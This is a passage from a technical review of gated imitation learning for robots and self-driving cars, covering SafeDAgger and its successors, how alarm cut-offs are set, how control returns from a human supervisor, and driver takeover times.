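If 20% of the examples are unsafe, w is 4 and f reaches 0.5 when p is 0.2. If 2% are unsafe, w is 49 and f reaches 0.5 when p is 0.02. With this weighting, a threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm for any image riskier than average. This prevents the classifier from never raising an alarm, but it could produce many false alarms when disagreement is rare, and f no longer estimates a probability. Neither SafeDAgger's loss nor LazyDAgger's has such a weight. Corbière and colleagues also tried focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly.

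Weighting treats all unsafe images alike, though some kinds are much rarer than others. Straight driving dominated the recordings of Bicer and colleagues. They replaced the yes-or-no classifier with a seven-class one, with one class for safe driving and six for unsafe driving, divided by speed (low or high) and road (left turn, right turn or straight). In each round they measured how weak the learner was in each class and called the supervisor mainly for the weakest ones. Over ten rounds, only 55 of the 3,200 images the supervisor labelled showed straight roads. On three unseen tracks, the learner's average distance from the supervisor's actions was 0.48, 0.33 and 0.33, against 0.55, 0.50 and 0.36 for a standard SafeDAgger with the same number of labels. These figures measure imitation, not crashes. The method also has trouble with rare classes. Low-speed right turns came out as a strength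 in every round, which they attribute to the training track having few of them.

### The racing experiment

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with the road surfaces redrawn to look like multi-lane highways. They used seven tracks for training and three for testing. Each training track had 40 other cars, all driven by the rule-based program that also served as supervisor. The program kept each car in its lane and accelerated to the speed limit. Behind a slower car, it changed lanes if possible and otherwise braked.

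After the initial behaviour cloning, Zhang and Cho (2017) ran three rounds of gated driving, which added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 selected images. They compared this method with plain DAgger, in which the learner had full control after the initial stage. They sampled the same number of images from DAgger's in each round, so both learners trained on equal amounts of data. They report that DAgger needed up to 39 times as many supervisor queries. That ratio fits the last round, in which DAgger needed 390,000 queries and the gated method 10,000. The ratio would be at most 13 in the first two rounds and about 17 over all three.

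Each learner then drove up to three laps of each test track, once alone and once in traffic, and a run ended as soon as the car left the track. With the classifier on, even the initial learner completed all its laps without damage, and the supervisor drove about 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. After the third round, SafeDAgger's learner also drove perfectly with the classifier off, while DAgger's learner improved more slowly. With the classifier on, the supervisor's share of the driving fell much faster for SafeDAgger's learner than for DAgger's.

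Zhang and Cho suspect that SafeDAgger learns faster because the classifier keeps selecting examples that are hard for the current learner. That is plausible, and giving behaviour cloning more data did not have the same effect. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of selection, because SafeDAgger also differs from DAgger in letting the supervisor steer during collection, which keeps the car on the road and changes what the images show.

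Perfect laps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only 18 of them (three laps on each of three tracks in two conditions). If laps were independent, a car that failed on 15% of them would still complete all 18 about one time in twenty. Zhang and Cho report no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the classifier, so it may have handed over at the right moments, or so often that the timing hardly mattered. Comparing it with a gate that handed over at random for the same 7% or 11% of the time would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

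Hecker and colleagues did make such a comparison. They let the predictor choose which stretches a person should drive and compared the remaining failures with those that remained when handovers came at regular intervals. They counted a failure when the learner's steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a tolerance. The table shows the gain in safety over regular handovers.

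| Share of driving done by a person | Tolerance 5° and 2 km/h | Tolerance 7° and 3 km/h | Tolerance 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

So the timing of the alarms carries information, and the predictor also beat a gate based on the learner's uncertainty. The gain is small under the strictest tolerance, perhaps because many of the "failures" then come from ordinary noise in human driving. But these results were calculated from recordings in which a person drove the whole time, whereas Zhang and Cho's learner and gate actually controlled the car.

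SafeDAgger's simulation left out much of what makes a handover difficult. The supervisor was a program that never got tired, was always ready, and could take over within a single control step, at 30 steps a second. At 50 miles per hour, a car travels about 45 metres in the two seconds a person might need to look up and grasp the situation. The other cars all followed the supervisor's own rules, so the classifier never encountered drivers who behaved differently.

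Some later results under the name SafeDAgger provide little evidence of how well a trained classifier would do, because the versions tested did not have one. The SafeDAgger baseline in *ASkDAgger* (2025) decides from the learner's own value estimates, on the grounds that Zhang and Cho had likened their classifier to a value function. The version that Menda and colleagues tested used the true discrepancy. *TubeDAgger* (2025) still describes SafeDAgger as a separately trained binary classifier, under the name "doubt model".

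### Predicting disagreement one second ahead

An alarm at the moment the learner and supervisor disagree comes too late for a human driver. Zhang and Cho therefore did one more run in which the classifier predicted whether the learner would deviate from the supervisor one second later. They report the result in two sentences, saying that they saw "a similar trend" and that this makes the algorithm realistic to deploy. They give no figures for laps, damage or the supervisor's share of the driving, and the supervisor in their simulator did not need the extra second. The run shows at most that such a classifier can be trained and used, not that a person could take over in time.

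They also don't explain how they made the labels. The obvious way is to give each image the label of the one recorded 30 steps later:

y_t = 1 if d(x_{t+30}) > τ, and 0 otherwise

This label is slightly mismatched to the classifier's task when it comes from recordings of the supervisor's driving, because the later image shows where the car went with the supervisor at the wheel. On the road, the learner would steer during that second and might end up somewhere else. The longer the warning, the further the two paths can diverge.

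The system built by Hecker and colleagues takes four samples a second and labels an image hazardous if the learner fails at that sample or at any of the next eight, which span two seconds. A brief error therefore marks a whole stretch of road, which makes hazardous labels more common. If the learner failed independently at 5% of samples, 37% of images would be labeled hazardous. Real errors cluster, so the true increase is smaller. The labels come from recordings of human driving, so they too describe a future in which the learner never had control.

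Podolinsky and colleagues avoid that mismatch by training on runs in which the robot's own policy acted. People marked the moment at which each failed run went wrong, and the researchers compared several ways of labelling the steps around it. They expected that steps after a failure would teach a detector to recognize a failed run rather than what leads up to one. Training on the steps before the failure and excluding those after it improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate. The detector uses the policy's internal features and takes less than a millisecond per step. It needed 3,180 annotated runs, including many failures. Researchers can let a robot arm drop a cup a few hundred times to collect training data, but they can't let a car fail repeatedly on a public road.

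## Setting the level at which the alarm sounds

Once the classifier is trained, an engineer must still choose the alarm cut-off, which is the output f(x) at which the supervisor takes over. The cut-off sets how likely a disagreement must be before the robot hands over control. An engineer can change it without the relabelling and retraining that a new tolerance requires. In Zhang and Cho's simulator, for instance, a steering difference of 0.06 exceeds the tolerance, but whether a 30% chance of such a difference justifies interrupting the supervisor is a separate decision.

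### What a miss costs

SafeDAgger uses the usual default cut-off of 0.5. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) explains that this is the default because standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, which makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. On a road they rarely are, since a false alarm may take up ten seconds of someone's time and a miss may wreck the car.

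Let p be the probability that the learner's action is outside tolerance, c_f the cost of a false alarm and c_m the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Staying silent then has an expected cost of p · c_m, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_f. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p · c_m > (1 − p) · c_f

which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

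If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 0.05. At an image where p is 0.10, the expected loss is then 1.9 without an alarm and 0.9 with one, in units of one false alarm, so the supervisor should take over even though the learner would be right nine times out of ten. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is probably legitimate.

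A correct alarm also takes up the supervisor's time. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data for a similar oversight: its cost table lists a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. If every alarm takes the supervisor an effort a, whether or not it is justified, c_m should be the cost of a miss minus a. For a miss that costs 20a, the cut-off is still 0.05. For a miss that costs 2a, it is 0.5, whereas forgetting to subtract a would give 0.33.

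Estimating these costs is harder than the algebra. The cost of a miss varies with the situation, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when costs differ from case to case, each case needs its own cut-off. A car could use a lower cut-off beside a parked lorry than on an empty road, which would partly make up for the crudeness of a single tolerance, but someone would have to estimate the cost of a miss in each place. The formula also treats every image as a separate decision. At 30 images a second, a miss may do no harm if the next image raises the alarm, while a single false alarm can occupy the supervisor for several seconds.

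The weighted loss already described can express the same preference. A weight of 19 on unsafe examples with a cut-off of 0.5 has the same effect, in theory, as an unweighted loss with a cut-off of 0.05. Doing both applies the preference twice, so the robot would call for help once the true probability of being unsafe reached about 0.3%. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the preference afterwards, partly because reweighting had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees he examined.

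### Why the outputs must be calibrated

The formula needs the true probability p, but the robot has only f(x). *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that a cost-based cut-off requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases correctly. If a classifier is calibrated, about 5% of the images for which it outputs about 0.05 are disagreements. Suppose a classifier instead outputs 0.02 for images where the learner is outside tolerance 10% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.05, the alarm does not sound for these images, and their average cost is 1.9 each, compared with 0.9 if it had sounded.

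Low cut-offs make calibration hard to check. If the classifier is calibrated, a hundred held-out images with outputs near 0.05 should contain about five disagreements, but chance will often produce two or eight. Neighbouring images from the same drive are also very similar, so the effective sample size is less than a hundred.

Even a calibrated classifier can trigger a handover at the wrong moments, because calibration concerns averages over groups, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out. For example, a classifier might output 0.04 for a group of images, of which 80% show a clear road with a 1% chance of disagreement and 20% show a lorry at the kerb with a 16% chance. The average is 4%, so the output is calibrated. But a cut-off of 0.05 leaves the learner in control for the whole group, including the lorry images, where the chance of disagreement is well above the cut-off.

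The classifier's probabilities become less accurate as the learner improves. Suppose that 20% of the images were unsafe when the classifier was trained, but only 2% are now. Elkan derives how a probability should change when the overall rate changes, assuming that the mix of images within the safe and unsafe groups stays the same. By his formula, an output of 0.05 now corresponds to a true probability of about 0.4%, and a true probability of 5% corresponds to an output of about 0.39. Keeping the cut-off at 0.05 would therefore produce many needless calls to the supervisor. The formula gives a rough correction at best, because a robot learner masters some kinds of bend before others, which makes Elkan's assumption doubtful.

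An engineer can also set the cut-off without probabilities, by trying every value on held-out data and keeping the one whose errors give the lowest total loss. This works even if the classifier's outputs only rank cases correctly, but the result is only as good as the held-out data. Elkan suggests much the same method for naive Bayes classifiers, whose outputs tend to be too extreme but well ordered.

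### Starting from the help available

Users often know how much help is available but not how bad a missed alarm would be. In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues let the user set a budget α_h, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for an intervention, and derive the cut-offs from it. They suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are on duty.

ThriftyDAgger gives each state two scores, the risk estimate and novelty, which measures how much the actions proposed by five copies of the learner vary. Each score's cut-off is the (1 − α_h)-quantile of its values over the states the learner has visited so far. With α_h at 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, about 100 states score above each cut-off. The program recomputes both cut-offs after every episode. Only the order of the scores matters, so neither score has to be a calibrated probability, and the same rule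 would work for the output of a discrepancy classifier.

The robot asks for help if either score is above its cut-off, and this can nearly double the budget. If the same 100 states exceed both cut-offs, the robot asks in 1% of states. If no state exceeds both, it asks in 2%. In general

share of states with a request = α_h + α_h − (share of states above both cut-offs)

In a simulated task with α_h set to 0.01, Hoque and colleagues measured 1.15% novelty switches and 0.79% risk switches, and they describe both rates as approximately within budget. That is true of each rate separately, but they add up to 1.94% if no switch counts as both. The appendix lists 84 interventions over the 5,847 training steps that the robot controlled, a rate of 1.44%. The figures would agree if some switches were counted as both, though the paper doesn't explain how it counted them. Setting each cut-off at the 1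 − α_h/2 quantile of its score would keep the total within budget on the states used to set the cut-offs, but new states could exceed them more often.

The budget limits how often the robot requests help, but not how long the supervisor then stays in control. In that training run, the 84 interventions took up 4,153 of 10,000 steps, so a person controlled the robot 42% of the time under a budget of 1%. Hoque and colleagues argue that limiting requests limits the supervisor's burden when switching takes much longer than the intervention. Switching may take that long for someone who has to put down other work, but probably not when an intervention lasts 49 steps on average.

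### Tracking the share of failures caught

*ASkDAgger* lets the user set an error rate directly. Its robots choose among ready-made skills, such as picking up an object at one point and placing it at another. When the learner's uncertainty exceeds a cut-off, the robot shows its plan to the supervisor, who approves it or supplies a better one. A program keeps adjusting the cut-off to hold one of three quantities at the user's target: sensitivity (the share of bad plans that lead to a request, or 1 minus the miss rate), specificity (the share of good plans that the robot carries out without asking), or the overall success rate of robot and supervisor together.

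The difficulty is that the supervisor judges only the plans for which the robot asks. A program that counted recorded failures alone would see the ones that the gate caught and none that it missed. For a sensitivity target, *ASkDAgger* deals with this as follows:

1. The program takes a window of recent plans, long enough to include a minimum number of known failures (15 in the robot tests).
2. Uncertainty tends to fall as the learner trains, so the program fits a straight line to this trend and shifts older values to the current level.
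3. It fits a logistic curve to the plans that the supervisor judged, which gives a probability of failure for each level of uncertainty.
4. For every plan that the supervisor never saw, it draws an artificial label, "failed" or "succeeded", with the probability given by the curve.
5. It finds the cut-off that would have caught the target share of failures, real and artificial. It repeats the draws several times and uses the median cut-off.

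The robot also asks the supervisor at random with a fixed probability r, whatever its uncertainty, so that some labels come from plans it was confident about. If the cut-off alone catches a share s of failures, the random requests raise the total share caught to s + r(1 − s). With r at 0.2 and a target of 0.9, s only has to be 0.875. The total can never fall below r, and a test with a target of 0.1 and r at 0.2 gave a total of 0.200.

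Most of the evidence comes from a test without a robot, in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits and requested labels when it was uncertain. The table gives averages over ten repetitions with r at 0.1. Its last column is the false-positive rate, calculated by subtracting the reported informedness (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from the reported sensitivity.

| Target share of failures caught | Share caught | Share caught without artificial labels | Correct answers that still led to a request |
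|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.236 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.350 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 45% |

The method tracks its target closely, but it needs the artificial labels to do so. Without them, the program sets the cut-off too high because nearly all its labels come from uncertain cases. Leaving out the correction for falling uncertainty was less harmful, giving 0.880 for a target of 0.9. But to catch 90% of failures, the program had to request labels for almost half of the answers that were already correct.

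*ASkDAgger* reports that sensitivity also stayed near the 0.9 target on four simulated tabletop tasks and on a real robot arm that put bolts into a model engine. Sensitivity was measured over a moving window of 50 failures, so a target of 0.9 allows five misses, and chance alone would often produce three or seven. False alarms caused little delay on the engine task, where the supervisor needed 3.7 seconds on average to approve a plan and 7.0 to supply a new one, while the arm took about 25 seconds to carry out an action. *ASkDAgger* is meant for slower decisions, because a robot that sends 30 commands a second cannot stop for a person to review each one.

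In the simulated tasks, *ASkDAgger* did as well as or better than versions of SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and a person had to supply fewer demonstrations from scratch. This comparison is of little help in setting a cut-off, because the SafeDAgger version was the reinterpretation already mentioned, which uses Q-values instead of a trained classifier, and because *ASkDAgger* also learned from approved plans and from failed plans that happened to achieve some other goal. According to a separate test, its advantage on unfamiliar objects came from learning from those failed plans.

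### Bounding the miss rate with a few examples

*ASkDAgger* adjusts its gate towards a target miss rate but does not prove that the gate will achieve it, and the accuracy of its artificial labels depends on the logistic curve used to produce them. Conformal calibration provides such a proof under stated assumptions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) apply it to robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* and need very few dangerous examples.

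For a discrepancy classifier, an engineer could collect 19 examples in which the learner was outside tolerance, none of them used in training, and set the cut-off at the lowest output among them. If a new disagreement comes from the same source, its output is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls below all the others with probability 1/20, so the gate misses at most 5% of disagreements. With 99 examples, the engineer could use the fifth-lowest output for the same 5% limit, and one odd example would affect the cut-off less. With fewer than 19, this method cannot guarantee the 5% limit.

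The classifier's outputs need not be calibrated. A poor classifier has the same bound on misses as a good one but raises more false alarms. Luo and colleagues observe that a system that always raises the alarm trivially meets the requirement, but in their tests on driver warnings and robotic grasping, many set-ups had false-alarm rates below 1%.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use labels from a person who watches the robot and stops it when it becomes unsafe. Their alarm goes off when the robot's state is close enough to one that the person flagged. In a simulated test with unseen obstacles, 52% of a quadcopter's demonstration flights ended in a collision. After calibration on 25 flagged states, with a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights collided, although the alarm went off often. These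 labels record a person's judgment of danger rather than disagreement with a supervisor's action, but the same ranking argument applies to both.

The bound holds only on average over all the sets of examples that the engineer might have collected. With 19 examples, about one set in seven would give a gate whose true miss rate is above 10%. Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to a single driver, who may never have more than one collision, but it should worry a company with a large fleet.

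The requirement that new disagreements come from the same source as the old examples is the hardest to meet when the robot is still learning. Each round of training changes the learner's errors, so the old examples no longer represent them. Examples collected with the gate on are even less representative if the program records the supervisor's actions only after an alarm. Every recorded disagreement then has a classifier output at or above the old cut-off, so calibrating on these examples can never lower the cut-off, no matter how many disagreements the gate missed.

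### What each choice leaves open

For a given classifier, a single cut-off determines both the number of requests and the number of misses. If one is fixed, the other depends on how good the learner and the classifier are. Suppose the learner is outside tolerance in 200 of 10,000 states, and each request covers one state. If the cut-off is set to allow 100 requests, there will be at least 100 misses, even if the classifier ranks the states perfectly. If a worse learner is outside tolerance in 2,000 states, the robot still makes 100 requests, and the misses rise to at least 1,900.

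A target of catching 90% of disagreements limits the misses to 20 with the better learner and 200 with the worse, but it doesn't limit the number of requests. If false alarms occurred in 45% of harmless states, as in the digit test, the robot would ask for help about 4,600 times with the better learner and 5,400 times with the worse. The cost-based cut-off limits neither misses nor requests. It gives the lowest expected total cost if the probabilities and costs are right, but the supervisor has to handle however many requests result.

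Choosing a cut-off by budget still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a budget of 1% puts the cut-off at a calibrated output of 0.4, the robot keeps control even when the chance of disagreement is 39%. By the cost formula, that is sensible only if a miss is no more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a miss is worse than that has to allow more requests or train the learner further before relying on it.

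## Handing control over and taking it back

The cut-off determines when the supervisor takes over, but a gate also needs a rule for giving control back. SafeDAgger uses the same rule for both. At every step, the supervisor drives if the classifier's output is at least 0.5, and otherwise the learner drives.

### Why control flickers

Suppose the car drifts towards the verge and the output rises to 0.52. The supervisor steers back towards the lane for one step, the output drops to 0.49, and control returns to the learner. The car is still near the verge and the learner steers no better than before, so the next output may be 0.51. Control can pass back and forth for as long as the output stays near 0.5. Random variation in the output is enough to cause this. If the output is equally likely to fall on either side of 0.5 at each step, control changes hands at half the steps on average, or 15 times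 a second for a car that takes 30 commands a second.

A person can't supervise for a thirtieth of a second at a time. The gate's request would have turned off and on many times before a driver's hands reached the wheel.

Thermostats have the same problem. If a thermostat turned the heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20, the heater would switch on and off constantly once the room was warm, so the thermostat might turn it on at 19 and off at 21. Engineers call this hysteresis, and the gap between the two settings is the hysteresis band.

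### LazyDAgger's rule for returning control

Hoque and colleagues designed LazyDAgger to reduce context switches, which are changes of control in either direction. It keeps SafeDAgger's alarm but ends an intervention differently:

1. While the learner has control, the classifier checks each state. If its output reaches 0.5, the supervisor takes over.
2. The supervisor chooses an action, and the program stores it with the state as training data.
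3. The program also asks the learner what it would have done in that state, and computes the true discrepancy between the two actions.
4. If the discrepancy is below a second threshold, β_R, control returns to the learner. Otherwise the supervisor keeps it, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Once the supervisor acts, the program can compare the supervisor's action with the robot's, so it no longer needs the classifier's prediction. SafeDAgger kept using the classifier during interventions, so a mistaken "safe" could end one almost as soon as it began. Cai and colleagues make the same distinction with two functions. The function that calls the human depends on the state and the robot's action, while the function that decides whether the human should continue also depends on the human's action.

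β_R is normally stricter than the tolerance β_H that defines the classifier's labels. It was a tenth of β_H for two of the simulated robots and half of it for Ant, the four-legged one. If both numbers limit the squared distance, one of Ant's joint commands can be off by 0.4 before a state counts as unsafe, but has to be within 0.28 of the supervisor's before control returns, assuming the other joints match.

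LazyDAgger only loosely resembles a thermostat, which measures temperature at both ends of its band, because it uses a predicted probability for the alarm and a measured discrepancy for the return. Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm when the robot's and supervisor's actions already agree. The supervisor acts once and the return test passes, but the program then runs the classifier on the next state. If the output is still above 0.5, the supervisor has to act again. The classifier's errors can therefore still prolong an intervention, although they can no longer cut one short.

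LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions during training. The robot executes the noisy action, and the program records the original one. A car trained this way would drift slightly off the supervisor's path, and the data would then include the supervisor's corrections from there. The noise can be large, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 on HalfCheetah, where commands run from −1 to 1. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but probably not in a real car.

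When Hoque and colleagues went back to using the classifier to decide when to return control to the robot, the trained robot did worse on two of the three simulated robots and about as well on the third, Walker2D. When they removed the noise instead, it did worse on all three. The full version also collected more supervisor actions than either reduced version, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

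### Counting the supervisor's time

Longer interventions use more of the supervisor's time, and fewer switches save some. To weigh these against each other, Hoque and colleagues define supervisor burden as

B = L · C + D

C is the expected number of context switches in an episode, and D is the expected number of actions the supervisor takes. L, the latency, is the time one switch takes, measured in supervisor actions.

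If a supervisor gives 20 actions in total, ten interventions of two actions each need 20 switches, so the burden is 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each need only four switches, so the burden is 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions (L = 5), the burdens are 120 and 40. The formula uses the same L for taking control and giving it up, although letting go of a joystick is presumably quicker than walking over to a robot and working out what has gone wrong.

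A long intervention can also make later ones unnecessary. *AURA* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate city streets with human help, compares 0.2-second takeovers with those of one, two and three seconds in 29 test scenarios. Longer takeovers were less frequent because they covered moments that would otherwise have triggered new requests, but the human spent more time in control overall.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on L. If LazyDAgger needs more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger but fewer switches, the two burdens are equal at a break-even latency of

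L* = (D_Lazy − D_Safe) / (C_Safe − C_Lazy)

Above L*, LazyDAgger is the lighter burden. The table shows the simulated results.

| Simulated robot | Reduction in context switches compared with SafeDAgger | Break-even latency, in supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | 0.0 |
| Walker2D | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |

On HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger put less burden on the supervisor than SafeDAgger even if switching took no time. On Ant, its burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions. At 30 commands a second, that is about a quarter of a second, much less than a person needs to take over. SafeDAgger used fewer supervisor actions on Ant, but this may not be a real advantage, because its learner performed worse than the others.

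These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the return rule, because Hoque and colleagues kept the 20% rule's tolerance for SafeDAgger but raised LazyDAgger's to reduce switching. A higher tolerance leads to fewer alarms however control is returned. In addition, the supervisors were programs, and each result is an average of three runs.

### Folding a cloth

The trials on a real robot come closer to isolating the return rule. An ABB YuMi robot had to smooth a crumpled ten-inch square of fabric, align it with the workspace and fold it into a triangle, all within 15 actions. Hoque and colleagues trained its policy on 20 demonstrations and did not update it during the trials. When the robot asked for help, a person clicked and dragged on an overhead image to show where to grip the fabric and which way to pull it.

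| Totals over ten trials | No supervisor | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that completed alignment | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Trials that completed the fold | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Context switches | none | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor actions | none | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

Under SafeDAgger's rule an intervention lasted 1.3 actions on average, compared with about four under LazyDAgger's, and was often too short to get the fabric past a difficult stage. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures happened because the robot reached the limit of 15 actions. Hoque and colleagues say that the robot was making progress in these trials but too slowly, so a higher limit might have narrowed the difference between the two methods.

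The two burdens are equal when

53L + 34 = 21L + 43

so 32L = 9, and L is 9/32, or 0.28. LazyDAgger was therefore the lighter burden as long as a switch took more than about a quarter of the time of one action. Per completed fold, it was lighter at any latency. Even if switching took no time, the person supplied 17 actions for each success under SafeDAgger's rule and about 5 under LazyDAgger's. But the person also made nearly half of all the moves in the LazyDAgger trials, against a quarter in the SafeDAgger trials, so some of the extra successes came from a human doing more of the work.

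In these trials β_R was equal to β_H, so the results don't show whether a stricter return threshold helps. The trials also didn't include added noise or retraining. The more likely cause of the improvement is that LazyDAgger tested the true discrepancy before returning control, while SafeDAgger relied on the classifier's prediction.

Ten trials per method is a small sample. If the rules were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time, so LazyDAgger's rule probably is better at this task. How much better is unclear, because the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates run from 44% to 97% for LazyDAgger and from 3% to 56% for SafeDAgger. (Both of LazyDAgger's failures were trials in which the robot did not ask for help when it needed it, which no return rule can fix.)

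### Waiting for agreement to last

LazyDAgger returns control to the learner once the learner and supervisor agree for a single step, which may be a coincidence. Suppose the learner holds the steering at 0.10 through a bend while the supervisor turns the wheel from −0.20 to 0.30. Their commands match briefly as the supervisor passes 0.10, so LazyDAgger could return control in the middle of a manoeuvre the learner isn't following.

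*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that measures how unfamiliar a state is, not disagreement. The supervisor keeps control until this score has stayed below its threshold for a set number of steps in a row. On HalfCheetah, this wait reduced takeovers from 1,985 to 708 without a clear effect on the trained robot's reward.

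They also added the wait to a simplified LazyDAgger that used the true discrepancy in both directions. Takeovers fell from 3,437 to 759 in a racing game and from 1,238 to 876 in a maze. Two thresholds alone may not stop the flicker, since the racing game had 3,437 takeovers without the wait. The game's car has only four commands (forward, backward, left and right), so the discrepancy probably jumps from zero to a large value and rarely falls between the two thresholds. On HalfCheetah, takeovers fell from 312 to 78, but only because the supervisor took over once in each episode and never gave control back, and the robot learned poorly. A low number of switches therefore doesn't mean the method worked, which is why the burden formula also counts the supervisor's actions.

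A strict return test can keep a human supervisor in control too long in the same way, because people's commands vary. For example, a learner might match the supervisor's average action exactly on a robot with eight joints, while the supervisor's own commands vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each joint. With a tolerance of 0.16 on the squared distance between their actions, the two agree at about 96% of steps, but with a return threshold a tenth as large, they agree at about 1%. The supervisor would then have to stay in control for around 100 steps on average for one agreement, although the learner was ready from the start, and five agreements in a row would almost never happen.

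*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a program that compares the robot's plans with action sequences from successful earlier runs, rather than comparing the learner with the person. Each plan is a short sequence of actions for the robot arms. The program gives the operator control after several plans in a row lack support in those runs, and returns it to the robot after several supported plans, with separate thresholds for each direction. While the robot has control, the program looks for matches only around the current stage of the task. When deciding whether to return control, it searches all the recordings, since the operator may have finished part of the job. Tang and Zhi report that this took less operator time than letting the operator decide when to intervene, and led to more successes after retraining.

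LazyDAgger's return test and Tang and Zhi's both depend on what the learner would do while someone else has control. Planning ahead complicates this. *I3L* (2026), which describes a system for training robots with arms, warns that a command to hold still during a correction does not count as a prediction of what the policy would have done. When the person releases control, the robot also discards any plan it made before the correction and waits for a new one.

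Another solution is to let the expert finish the task after an alarm, as *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Each episode then has at most one takeover, so control cannot flicker between the robot and the expert, but the timing of the alarm matters more. If it comes too early, the expert demonstrates what the robot can already do. If it comes too late, the recording begins after the robot has gone wrong and omits part of what it needed to learn. *TimelyDAgger* uses the expert's first few actions to judge the timing. It makes alarms easier to trigger if the expert began by undoing the robot's last movement, and harder if there was nothing to undo and the robot would have acted much as the expert did. Zhao and colleagues report higher success after retraining than with other gates in most of their tests, for the same number of expert actions.

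### When the robot cannot wait

Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause during a handover. A piece of fabric lies still on the table, so a slow handover only delays the task. Some industrial work is similar. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports that an operator took 3 to 10 seconds to gain manual control of a stopped robot, over 20 trials. This delay adds to L but puts nothing at risk.

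A car keeps moving between the alarm and the moment the driver takes the wheel, so something has to steer it. In SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger, only the learner could do this, even though the classifier predicts that its commands are wrong. Biré and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same weakness, because an immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous in real time.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from automated cars. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals. One earlier analysis it covers found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a system designed for the average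 driver would fail many others. In a simulator test with 60 people, described in UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off after 7 to 8 seconds.

After taking the wheel, a driver still needs time to brake or change lanes. Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the warning times recommended by ten studies, and found that this left a mean of 6 seconds for the manoeuvre. In their simulator experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the 57 participants also did best, and felt most comfortable, with about 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. But every warning came 7 seconds ahead, so only people who reacted within a second or two had that much time left, and the result may partly reflect that people who react quickly also drive well.

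Adding 5 to 6 seconds to the average takeover time gives a warning of about 8 or 9 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers 210 to 240 metres in that time. For the slower drivers in the German test, the warning would be 12 to 14 seconds, and the car would cover up to 390 metres. These are rough figures, since the studies measured takeover differently and mostly in simulators. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds on real roads, according to Liang and colleagues.

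Even drivers who are already watching the road lose some safety margin when they take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied recordings of people taking over from driver-assistance systems that they were supposed to be supervising. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch on average. The handover didn't necessarily cause the danger, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until somebody brakes hard enough. But an alarm raised at the last moment leaves the driver to deal with part of the emergency.

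Zhang and Cho's longest prediction was one second ahead, which is far too little warning for a driver who is doing something else. To give 8 or 9 seconds' warning at 30 images a second, the classifier would have to predict a disagreement about 250 images in advance. That may be feasible for a sharp bend or roadworks, which are visible from a distance or marked on a map, but not for a car that will pull out six seconds from now. Drivers may also take very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them, as Liang and colleagues note.

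When a hazard is sudden, the car needs a way to protect itself until the driver is ready. Liang and colleagues describe automated cars that begin to slow down when they issue the takeover request. Slowing down gives the driver more time, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. The braking controller must also work in situations where the learned policy fails.

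## Keeping the classifier current as the robot learns

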